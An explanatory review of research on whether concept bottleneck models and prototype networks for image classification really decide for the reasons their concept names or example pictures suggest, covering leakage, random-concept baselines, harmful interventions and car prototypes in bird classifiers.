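Schmalwasser and colleagues drew random concept layers of increasing size, froze them and trained only a sparse linear head. They used four image collections: small everyday photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), photographs of 200 bird species (CUB), and synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. As they added concepts, accuracy on all four rose towards that of the backbone without a bottleneck. A separate linear decoder also got steadily better at reconstructing the backbone's outputs from the random scores, as the theory predicts. Concept layers trained on real concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

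### One species per concept

Names can also fail for a reason unrelated to the number of concepts. VLG-CBM, the model Srivastava and colleagues introduced alongside their theorem, gets its training labels automatically. A language model lists visual features for each category, and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt describes, searches the training images for them. To save work, it searches for a category's features only in images of that category.

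De Santis and colleagues tested this procedure on CUB by replacing every concept name with a random word. They put "bird" in front of each word, as in "bird pizza", so that the detector would find at least a few matches. They did not change the number of concepts or their assignment to species. The model still came close to the accuracy of the ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

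Suppose "bird pizza" is assigned to the Brewer's sparrow. The detector checks for it only in photographs of Brewer's sparrows and marks some of them as matches. Every other photograph counts as showing no bird pizza. The concept layer can fit these labels most easily by recognising Brewer's sparrows, and the head can then identify the species from the bird pizza score alone. The explanation "it's a Brewer's sparrow because of the bird pizza" then means only that the bird looks like a Brewer's sparrow.

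So this feature does have a meaning, but its name is wrong. A sensible name can be wrong in the same way. If the detector had searched for "streaked crown" only in photographs of Brewer's sparrows, the feature could have become the same species detector, and the explanation would have looked convincing.

When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts. Real concepts now did slightly better than random ones when the head could use only a few concepts. These results suggest that the original accuracy came largely from how the labels were assigned.

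### Limiting the concepts per decision

Random concepts work best in large numbers, so an obvious fix is to limit how many the head can use. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero head weights per category. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, so that a person can inspect every concept behind a decision.

This clearly benefits the decision logic. A common shortcut is to show users only the five largest weights of a head that uses many more. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all the other weights and counted how many predictions changed. In three earlier concept models, 49%, 81% and 98% of predictions changed, so a list of five concepts would have explained their decisions poorly. In VLG-CBM, whose head they had trained at an NEC of 5, 0.12% changed.

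The limit works less reliably against meaningless features. A random concept layer scored only 18.04% on ImageNet at an NEC of 5, compared with 59.74% for VLG-CBM, when the backbone was CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. But on CUB, with ResNet-18 as the backbone and five features per species, the random layer scored 68.91%. That was below VLG-CBM's 75.79% but 15 points above the 53.51% of LF-CBM, an earlier model with named concepts.

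One likely reason is that this backbone had already learned to tell the bird species apart. Another is that the five features for each species are selected during training. The random layer had 512 features, which allows about 290 billion sets of five, and some of these will be useful by luck.

De Santis and colleagues proposed a more flexible measure, the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and category, it multiplies every concept score by its weight, ignores the signs, and counts how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. It then averages these counts. If the products are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the largest two make up 90% of the total and the largest three make up 96%, so the count is three. NEC would count all five weights. With a threshold of 100%, the two measures are the same.

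The difference between NCC and NEC matters when there are few categories. With three categories, an NEC of 5 limits the model to 15 concepts in total, even if different images of the same category need different concepts. For example, a peeled pineapple and a pineapple in a field share few visual features. On skin lesion images in seven categories, the model of De Santis and colleagues could use 47 concepts at an NCC of 5 but only 29 at an NEC of 5.

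On CUB, their own model did better with real names than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards. They acknowledge that even a low NCC does not eliminate leakage, since models trained on random words remain far more accurate than chance. Neither measure can detect the bird pizza problem, because a feature that has turned into a species detector can identify the species without other features and so gives an excellent NEC or NCC.

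*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) limits the number of concepts by arranging them in a decision tree. Each branching point uses its own small set of concepts to divide the remaining categories, until only one is left. This is meant to stop a model from using "doors" to recognise cats, for example, because concepts for vehicles would mostly sit on a different branch. On CIFAR-10, random words raised the tree's accuracy less than that of an ordinary bottleneck with the same number of concepts. This fits the theorem, since each branching point has only a few random features. The tree reduces the problem but does not remove its cause, because each branching point still applies a linear rule to linear concept scores.

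### A nonlinear concept layer

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* prevents the collapse by putting a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between the two linear steps of its concept layer. The model as a whole therefore no longer reduces to W f(x).

With this change, the choice of concepts did matter. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered the nonlinear model's accuracy by about 25 points but made almost no difference to the linear model's. However, the nonlinear model was less accurate overall, scoring 82.27% against the linear model's 87.96%. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this comparison, but it gives the same 82.27% for ImageNet100 elsewhere.

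The method recovers some of the lost accuracy, reaching about 85.5%, by training the head to imitate a linear classifier that works directly on the backbone. This remedy is slightly odd because that classifier doesn't use concepts. The more closely the head imitates it, the more reason there is to suspect that the concept scores carry other information. The paper says that models trained this way need further checks for leakage.

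The 25-point drop is also only weak reassurance. The nonlinear model in that experiment was the one with the extra training, so with random strings it must still have scored about 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The model's design helps explain this score. If r is the output of the ReLU, the concept layer's second step computes W₂r. That step and the head are both linear, so together they compute W_f W₂ r and collapse into one linear layer, as before. With enough concepts, the head can therefore bypass the concept scores and use r directly, though it can't bypass the ReLU. Random strings presumably do worse because training r to predict similarity to gibberish preserves less of the information the task needs.

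The paper also proposes checking concepts before training. For each image, the check measures how evenly the similarity ratings are spread over the 100 highest-rated concepts, on the assumption that relevant concepts will produce a few clear matches. The measure is entropy, which is 4.61 for a perfectly even spread, so lower scores are better. With an image-text model called SAIL, relevant concepts scored 3.66 on ImageNet100, Roman law terms 4.50 and random strings 4.57. With CLIP, however, Roman law terms (4.42) scored slightly better on CUB than the human-chosen bird attributes (4.46), so the check is unreliable, at least with that model.

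### Swapping in a rule that takes the names seriously

A trained head adapts to whatever features it is given, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what those features mean. Schmalwasser and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed head. Each of their synthetic pictures shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 categories. Anyone who knows the true attributes can write the correct rule for each category in advance. If the concept scores measure what they are named for, those rules should work on them.

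| How the concept layer was trained | Accuracy with a trained head | Accuracy with the fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels on pictures from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from DINOv3, an image model | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| True labels on visually different pictures | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 1.00 | 0.04 |

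The trained heads are nearly perfect in every row, but the fixed rule's accuracy ranges from perfect to barely above the 0.03 expected from guessing. Task accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish the first row from the last. When a head has been trained on its features, high task accuracy is no evidence that the features match their names.

It is not evidence against it either. In the first row, the features are accurate and correctly named. The fixed rule works even with a quarter of the labels altered at random, because random mistakes, unlike systematic ones, tend to cancel out in training. These experiments therefore show that a model with good features and a model with bad ones can have the same accuracy and equally readable heads, not that all bottleneck features are meaningless.

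Beating a random baseline doesn't prove that features are meaningful, either. VLG-CBM beat one on every dataset that Srivastava and colleagues tried, and the bird pizza experiment shows that it can do well without meaningful names. But failing to beat one is a bad sign. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied this test by fixing either the directions of the units or their patterns of activation at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a few units had to predict a property of the input, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers edited units to change the model's behaviour. Scores like these can't show that training has found meaningful features, though some random units may well respond to things people can describe.

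The knee formula is somewhat better off than most of these models because it has only two features. If its backbone had 512 outputs, two random features would lower the bound in the theorem by just 0.4%. A head using them would do badly unless the outputs varied in very few directions. High accuracy would therefore suggest that A and B carry information about severe arthritis, but a feature that tracked the disease's severity would improve the head's predictions even more than one for bone spurs. The radiologists' grades make that less likely, though features trained on human labels can also leak.

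## When a named feature carries more than its name

Feature names are best justified when the features were trained on human labels, such as the radiologists' grades for the knee model. Researchers usually check such a feature by measuring its concept accuracy. For a yes-or-no concept, they round each score to 0 or 1 and count how often the result matches the human label on new images.

A feature can pass this check and still carry information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose every knee patient at a clinic has bone spurs, and mild and severe arthritis are equally common. The model's bone spur score is 0.91 for every mild case and 0.97 for every severe one. Both round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. But anyone who knows the score can tell whether the arthritis is mild or severe, which they couldn't tell from the presence of bone spurs because every patient has them.

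This extra information is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of it using mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true label for concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the correct answer to the task.

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The score is more informative about the answer than the true concept is.
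- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The score is more informative about some other concept than the true concept is.

A patient at the clinic is equally likely to be severe or not, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about severity. Learning that the patient has bone spurs doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the true concept carries 0 bits about severity. The score determines severity, so it carries 1 bit. If joint narrowing occurs in exactly the severe cases, the score also carries 1 bit about narrowing, and the model has both forms of leakage.

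These definitions compare a score with a label, and a label can be coarser than the concept. Perhaps the severe patients have larger spurs and the score rises with size, in which case the extra bit is still about bone spurs and a radiologist might not mind it. But the numbers would be the same if the score rose because of a mark from a portable X-ray machine. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example where the extra information is not about the concept. A model that has to predict whether someone is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

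*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead defines leakage as the model's task accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts. At the clinic, such a predictor can only guess and is right half the time. A head that predicts severe arthritis when the score is above 0.94 is always right, so the leakage is 50 percentage points. Unlike mutual information, this measure counts only leaked information that the head uses.

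Real scores vary continuously, so researchers have to estimate the mutual information, usually by training a classifier to see what it can recover. The estimate depends partly on the classifier. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the choice of classifier affected how stable their measurements were.

### The experiments of 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reused Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck and compared each with a predictor that received the radiologists' true grade for that concept. A model that passed on only the concept should do about as well as this predictor.

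When they trained backbone and head together, the one-concept models did far better. Their errors on the severity grade ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictors with the true grade. The best one-concept model was almost as accurate as the jointly trained model with all ten concepts, which had an error of 0.42. So the single score must have carried a lot of other information about severity.

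The gap mostly closed when Margeloiu and colleagues trained the backbone on the concept labels alone. They suggested that the only reliable method might be to train the backbone and head independently, with the head learning from true concepts. Even then, heat maps of the pixels behind a bird model's "wing pattern" concept covered the whole bird, although the researchers suspected that heat maps were a poor tool for this.

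Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both was always no and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. They trained one network to predict these concepts, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

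The leak occurs because the second network receives a confidence score instead of a yes or no. The first network's confidence that a digit isn't a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between fours and everything else. Different digits lie at different distances, so the score preserves some information about which digit it is. However, the second network had two hidden layers of 128 units, so the experiment doesn't show that a short, readable rule would have captured the same pattern.

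Leakage was worse when a concept was missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was yes if at least two were true. They labelled only the first two concepts and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half.

A model that uses only the two labelled concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. Half of the "yes" cases have both concepts and rank above every "no" case. The other half have one, so they rank above the half of the "no" cases that have neither and tie with the half that have one. The AUC is therefore ½ + ½ × (½ + ½ × ½) = 0.875, which a network trained on the true labels also achieved. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and each of its two scores predicted the third, unlabelled concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

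An extra unnamed unit was meant to absorb the missing concept but did not do so reliably. The head also gave the first concept more importance than it has in the true rule. This is a problem for anyone who reads the weights as an explanation. Mahinpei and colleagues note that a model's predicted score for "increased tremors" might be an excellent sign of Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves hardly correlate with the disease in the data.

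### All of the concept, but not only the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, trace leakage to the training objective. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a score if the concept can be predicted from it, so the score has to contain all the information about its concept.
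2. Nothing in the objective requires the score to contain only that information. A score that somehow encoded the entire image would satisfy it equally well.
3. Training on the task rewards anything that helps to predict the answer, including information that the concepts lack.
4. So a concept bottleneck model has no real bottleneck.

The argument shows that training permits leakage, but experiments are needed to measure how much occurs. In one experiment, researchers withheld some attributes of the pictures from the concept set. They then measured how much the model's concept representations reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the true concepts already explained.

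Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty when a score can't be predicted from its concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the raw score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. At the clinic, it would pull the scores of both groups of patients towards 3, erasing the difference between them. The table compares ordinary models with minimal ones under the strongest penalty.

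| Pictures | Leaked information, ordinary / minimal | Concept accuracy, ordinary / minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary / minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm holding an object) | 28.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes in a room) | 18.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% / 17.6% | 84.8% / 84.8% | 73.8% / 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% / 2.4% | 96.3% / 95.8% | 77.6% / 73.5% |

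As at the clinic, concept accuracy on the first two collections is perfect whether or not the scores leak. The MPI3D task was to name the object's shape, and the concepts were other properties, such as colour and size. The ordinary model named the shape almost perfectly from scores for properties that provide little information about it. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the minimal model's much lower accuracy is not a defect, because it reflects what the concepts can support. Two earlier designs that give the head yes-or-no concepts instead of scores had similarly low accuracy, at 24.2%.

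The remedy was much less effective on photographs, removing only about a twentieth of the leaked information on CIFAR-10 and roughly a third on CUB. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on such varied images. Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a large enough set of concepts can still carry extra information, even when the concepts are random.

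### The case for some leakage

Few people would use a model that names a shape correctly a quarter of the time when another is almost always right. Espinosa Zarlenga builds a defence of leakage on this kind of trade-off:

1. Real concept sets are usually incomplete. The image contains information about the answer that the concepts lack, or in symbols, I(Y; X | C) > 0.
2. A head that reads only pure concepts can't use that information, so it is less accurate than it could be.
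3. A large loss of accuracy makes a model impractical, even if it is easier to interpret.
4. Practical models therefore need some way for information beyond the concepts to reach the head, and that is leakage.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that labelling a dataset for m concepts costs m times as much as labelling it for one, and that few datasets have concept labels. Whether the third premise holds depends on the use. Someone sorting holiday photographs may care only about accuracy, but a doctor who has to justify an operation may prefer a less accurate model that gives its real reasons.

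Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without giving a measurable definition of interpretability, so that nobody could prove them wrong. He proposes to judge models by three tests that researchers already use:

- Task fidelity: how accurate the model's answers are.
- Concept fidelity: how well its concept scores match the true concepts.
- Intervenability: whether its answers improve as a person replaces more of its scores with true values.

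He considers leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the leaked part R supplies the information about Y that the concepts C lack, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The second, localisation, is that the information about each concept is in the component that a person changes when correcting that concept, not in the leaked part. To encourage this, he adds to the training loss the task error after all the concept scores are replaced with their true values.

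He tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The leaky model's head took these 22 scores and 500 unnamed units as input. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, while a model trained to leak as little as possible identified 47.6%. Their concept scores had similar AUCs, 93.7% and 93.9%. The leaky model also improved more with corrections. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the two heads and found that, on average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra loss term, the overlap fell to 2.0.

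These results show that leakage does not always ruin a concept model, but they are less reassuring about the reasons for individual decisions. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the other was wrong, presumably because of the unnamed units in most cases. The comparison covers the five largest weights but not the other 517, and hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, as they often did in the earlier concept models that Srivastava and colleagues tested.

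It also matters where the extra information is. In this model, most of it presumably passes through unnamed units, whereas at the clinic it is inside a score called "bone spurs". Espinosa Zarlenga counts both as leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues exclude separate channels like the unnamed units from their definition, because a model that openly uses more than its concepts can legitimately outperform a predictor given only the concepts. Their distinction seems more useful here, because a reader who sees 500 unnamed inputs knows that the explanation has a gap, but would have no reason to suspect one from the label "bone spurs".

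Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that experts often give them too. A non-leaky model with an incomplete concept set can't explain everything about the task either. This is true, but the comparison treats two kinds of incompleteness as one. The non-leaky model's concepts leave out some of what determines a bird's species, but they can still account for everything that determined the model's answer. The leaky model's concepts leave out part of what determined its answer, and someone asking "why this decision?" wants to know what determined it.

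### What overwriting a score can test

Intervenability seems to come closest of the three tests to showing whether a model decides for the stated reasons. If a person sets "bone spurs" to its true value and the prediction improves, the head apparently uses bone spurs as an expert would. But overwriting a score discards whatever the backbone computed for it, so *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) describes intervention as a test of "the other side of the bottleneck", meaning whether the prediction responds to the concept values.

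A large gain in accuracy from correcting a model's concept scores can be a sign that the scores were poor. Suppose two knee models have no unnamed units and the same head, which is right 90% of the time when given the true concepts. One has a good backbone and is right 88% of the time before any correction. The other has a backbone that scores the mark of a portable machine as bone spurs, and it is right 60% of the time. Once a doctor has corrected every score, both models are right 90% of the time, because the head no longer uses either backbone's output. The gain is 2 points for the first model and 30 for the second.

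Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary deep network with no penalty for wrong concept scores. During training, he sometimes overwrote 22 of its units with the true concept values, so that the rest of the network learned how to respond to them. The finished network improved when people supplied true concepts. Its 22 units also came to track the concepts to some extent, with an average AUC of 80.8%, compared with 93.7% for the model trained on concept scores. He concedes that intervenability depends partly on the head and can't be inferred from the concept scores alone.

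Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish interventions in which a person corrects the score, called confirmation, from those in which a person edits the image itself, called manipulation. An example of manipulation is enhancing faint dots on a photograph of skin until the model detects them. Only manipulation involves the backbone, so it comes closer to answering the doctor's question of what the model would have predicted for the same knee without spurs.

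Confirmation can still expose a leak. The clinic's head has its cut-off at 0.94, so if a doctor confirms that a mild patient has bone spurs by setting the score to 1, the prediction changes from mild to severe, even though the model had already identified the spurs correctly. If the doctor does this for everyone, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Almudévar and colleagues saw a weaker version of this in experiments, where correcting many concepts sometimes increased the errors of ordinary concept bottleneck models.

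### Corrections that do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga later co-authored *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026), which tests whether his two conditions make corrections safe. It proves that a correction can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

To illustrate their construction, suppose a knee's severity score is 1 point for bone spurs plus 10 points for joint narrowing, and only bone spurs have a label. The backbone outputs 1 for spurs or 0 for no spurs, and is wrong 1% of the time. It also outputs an unnamed number Z, which is 0 if its spur output matches whether narrowing is actually present (both present or both absent) and 1 if it doesn't. The head can compute narrowing from these two outputs.

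Suppose the backbone wrongly reports spurs in a patient with neither problem, whose true severity is 0. The report doesn't match the absence of narrowing, so Z is 1. The head's inputs are "spurs present, no match", which correctly imply no narrowing, so it predicts 1 and is off by one point. A doctor then corrects the report to "no spurs", but Z stays at 1. The inputs are now "spurs absent, no match", which imply narrowing, so the head predicts 10. Over all patients, correcting the spur reports raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Replacing 10 with larger numbers would increase the harm without limit.

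This shows that the two conditions do not guarantee benign leakage. It applies less to Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, which would penalise such a head because it minimises the error that remains after all the labelled concepts are corrected. But a person using a model with fifty concepts will probably correct only a few, and the method does not directly control what happens then.

Verghese and colleagues examined this with 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, correcting the scores one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average task loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. They then added a term that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, which reduced the share of such orders to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

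The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful however small the rise. The average worst rise was 0.0054 with Espinosa Zarlenga's term and 0.0004 with both terms. But these are averages over many photographs, and the errors on a few of them could be much larger.

On balance, the paper limits the defence of leakage but doesn't refute it. It accepts that concept sets are incomplete, and it shows that a leaky model can keep its accuracy while most of the harm from corrections disappears. But it finds that the harm grows as the concept set becomes less complete, which is when the argument for leakage is strongest.

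### Whether the rule still gives the reason

A score can leak extra information without making the explanation false, because the head may not use that information. The original knee formula predicts severe arthritis for every patient at the clinic because any bone spur score above 0.9 is enough, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 doesn't affect the prediction. The formula is wrong about the mild patients, but "because of your bone spurs" still accurately explains its prediction, provided that a knee without spurs would have scored low.

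With the cut-off at 0.94, the same sentence is false. The mild patients have bone spurs too, so the spurs can't explain why one patient is predicted severe and another mild. The reason is whatever raised the score from 0.91 to 0.97, which the rule doesn't identify.

If a model has a separate unnamed channel and its named scores are reasonably clean, those scores explain part of a decision. The size of that part varies between decisions, and a user would need to know it to judge how useful the explanation is.

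Many trained heads probably use both the concept and the surplus within a single score. The weight on "bone spurs" then reflects both the spurs and everything else in the score, and nobody can separate the two by reading the rule. A partial check is to give the head the same value for every patient with the same label and see which decisions change. If a decision changes, the named concepts were not enough to produce the original one. On MPI3D, the ordinary model had perfect concept scores and classified 99.9% of the shapes correctly, but heads limited to the information in the named concepts classified only a quarter correctly. For most of those pictures, an explanation in terms of the named concepts would have left out what made the answer right.

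## Features explained by showing examples

Some models explain a feature by showing examples of it instead of naming it. A prototype network shows a picture for each feature, and researchers work out what a sparse autoencoder's unit means from the images or passages that activate it most. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes a model that shows a clinician two recorded patients who resemble the current one. One survived only briefly and the other for a moderate time, so the current patient's risk is probably intermediate. The clinician can look up both records instead of trusting a label such as "bone spurs".

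A picture can't have the wrong name, but the explanation still claims that the new case resembles the example.

### From patches to a score

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a backbone describes each patch of a photograph with only two numbers. A prototype network would then work as follows:

1. During training, the network adjusts a prototype vector for the clay-coloured sparrow until it reaches, say, (1.2, 2.1).
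2. Projection replaces this vector with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of that species. If the nearest one is (1.0, 2.0) and comes from a sparrow's head, the prototype becomes (1.0, 2.0) and users see a picture of the head.
3. For a new photograph, the backbone turns two patches into (1.1, 1.9) and (3.0, 2.0). Their squared distances d² from the prototype are 0.02 and 4.
4. The formula log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), with ε = 0.0001, converts these into similarities of 3.93 and 0.22. The network keeps the larger one and marks that patch on the photograph.
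5. The head multiplies 3.93 by its weight for the species, say 1.2, and adds the result, 4.7, to the species' score.

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), which proposes a newer prototype design, describes projection as the step that ensures "intrinsic transparency". Projection guarantees that the stored vector is the backbone's description of that sparrow's head, but it doesn't show which property of the head produced the numbers 1.0 and 2.0. *This looks like what?* points out that the match doesn't specify whether shape, colour or texture counts. The rectangle that users see can also contain several things. In a network that told cheap neighbourhoods from expensive ones, the patches covered so much of the scene that it was unclear which part mattered.

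A reader can check all of the arithmetic above except the backbone's. The network measures similarity between vectors, but the person reading the explanation judges by eye whether two patches look alike, and nothing in the design makes the two agree.

The display can also leave out part of the decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) notes that users usually see only the most active prototypes, although less active ones may be needed to justify the answer. This can be fixed because the head's full sum is available.

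### Noise and compression

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration that a prototype network and a person can differ on whether two image patches are similar. They argued that people can understand the network's reasoning only if the two always agree, and they tested for disagreement in both directions on networks trained to identify birds.

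In one experiment, a network correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in a photograph. Researchers then added noise to parts of the photograph, too faint for people to notice, and the network matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach with a higher similarity score. It still identified the species correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed that the explanation was now wrong.

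The other experiment used JPEG compression, a common way of shrinking image files, instead of specially designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained new networks on the mixture. They then took compressed test photographs that the network had identified correctly and replaced them with the uncompressed originals. The two versions looked much the same to a person, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, and accuracy fell too. The networks had evidently learned to use the traces of compression, and viewers who saw a prototype's picture of a wing or a head had no reason to suspect this.

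I find the compression result more worrying because the same problem can arise by accident. If a hospital that treats severe arthritis stores its X-rays in a more compressed format than other hospitals, a "bone spur" prototype could partly represent that format. Hoffmann and colleagues urged caution but did not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They also found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

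### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further and changed the examples themselves. They trained ProtoViT, a recent prototype network, to identify the same 200 bird species. Its backbone is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and relates them to one another. They then replaced every prototype with the closest match from photographs of cars and trained the network a little further. They ran the experiment five times with each of three backbones. For comparison, they also took prototypes from 2,044 photographs of birds from 13 species outside the training set.

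| Backbone | Prototypes from the training birds | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

A bird classifier whose explanations were pictures of cars was only 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the original in the best case, and 6.7 points less accurate in the worst. For the two more accurate backbones, accuracy was about the same with cars as with unfamiliar birds. This suggests that most of the loss came from moving the prototype vectors, and that the content of the new pictures made little difference.

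The small example above helps explain why. Suppose the car patch closest to the sparrow prototype (1.0, 2.0) has the vector (1.1, 2.2). With this as the new prototype, the similarities of the two patches in the sparrow photograph become 2.49 and 0.24, instead of 3.93 and 0.22. The same patch still has by far the higher similarity, and raising the head's weight from 1.2 to 1.9 brings its contribution back to 4.7. The prototype serves as a reference point, so replacing it with a nearby one has little effect on the result, whatever picture the new one comes from. ProtoViT measures angles between vectors instead of distances, but the reasoning is similar.

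Accuracy depends on how the replacement is chosen, though. When Baniecki and Biecek used car photographs in the ordinary projection step, assigning them to bird species at random, accuracy was between 68.6% and 77.1%. Choosing the closest car patch for each existing prototype raised it by about 9 points on average.

Some of the resulting explanations are bizarre. One model identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes matched black wings to black car doors, or blue feathers to blue paintwork. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They also report that tampering with a prototype network for medical images can change its predictions while its explanations still look plausible.

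The experiment shows that a model can be accurate, have a readable head and have every prototype correspond to a real photograph while the photographs tell a viewer very little about birds. These three properties therefore can't establish that the original model's pictures are informative, and anyone defending them needs other evidence. The experiment doesn't show that the prototypes of an ordinary network are misleading, though, because it tested a changed model. The original sparrow prototype did come from a sparrow, and the backbone may have learned to recognise sparrows' heads.

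A car shown as a prototype in a bird classifier would be obviously irrelevant, but an irrelevant prototype on an X-ray would be much harder to spot, especially if the viewer expected it to make sense.

### What people make of the pictures

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how people respond to such explanations. They recruited 50 online participants for each of 19 studies, mostly on identifying birds, and hid the species' names so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Chen and colleagues' prototype network, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, they accepted 66.0% of the correct ones and 62.8% of the wrong ones.

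So the explanations from Chen and colleagues' network carried some information about whether it was right, but ProtoTree's carried hardly any. Kim and colleagues call the general tendency to believe the explanations confirmation bias. Participants did somewhat better when they had to pick the correct prediction from four. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with Chen and colleagues' network and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

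ProtoTree is a useful case because the study tested the rule and the features separately. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so most of them could follow that kind of rule. But when they looked for the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's own reasoning, they judged its predictions correctly only 52.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Their ratings of how similar the patches looked had a correlation of 0.06 with the model's similarity scores, so the readable rule helped them little because they couldn't tell whether its conditions held.

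*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. People are unreliable at rating vague qualities on a fine scale, and the questionnaire left out the model's similarity scores, which might have helped participants notice weak matches. The first criticism is a reason to doubt the figure of 0.06. Neither criticism seems enough to explain why people accepted most of the wrong predictions, although bird experts would probably have done better.

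### Designs that try to close the gap

Baniecki and Biecek accept that concept bottleneck models resist the car substitution. These models have no projection step, and their training ties each feature to a human label. The features can still leak, but a car door could not replace "has a black wing" without conflicting with the labels.

PIP-Net, a prototype network from 2023, is designed to bring the model's measure of similarity closer to human perception. During training, it makes two altered copies of each image and penalises the backbone for describing corresponding patches differently. The alterations are meant to preserve whatever a person would recognise. PIP-Net has no projection step either, so the car substitution doesn't apply to it. However, the backbone learns to ignore only the kinds of alteration that the designers thought of. *This looks like what?* observes that PIP-Net's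 prototypes fit human intuition better but still don't come with an explicit meaning. Another design, LucidPPN, shows users how much a match depends on colour but doesn't separate shape from texture.

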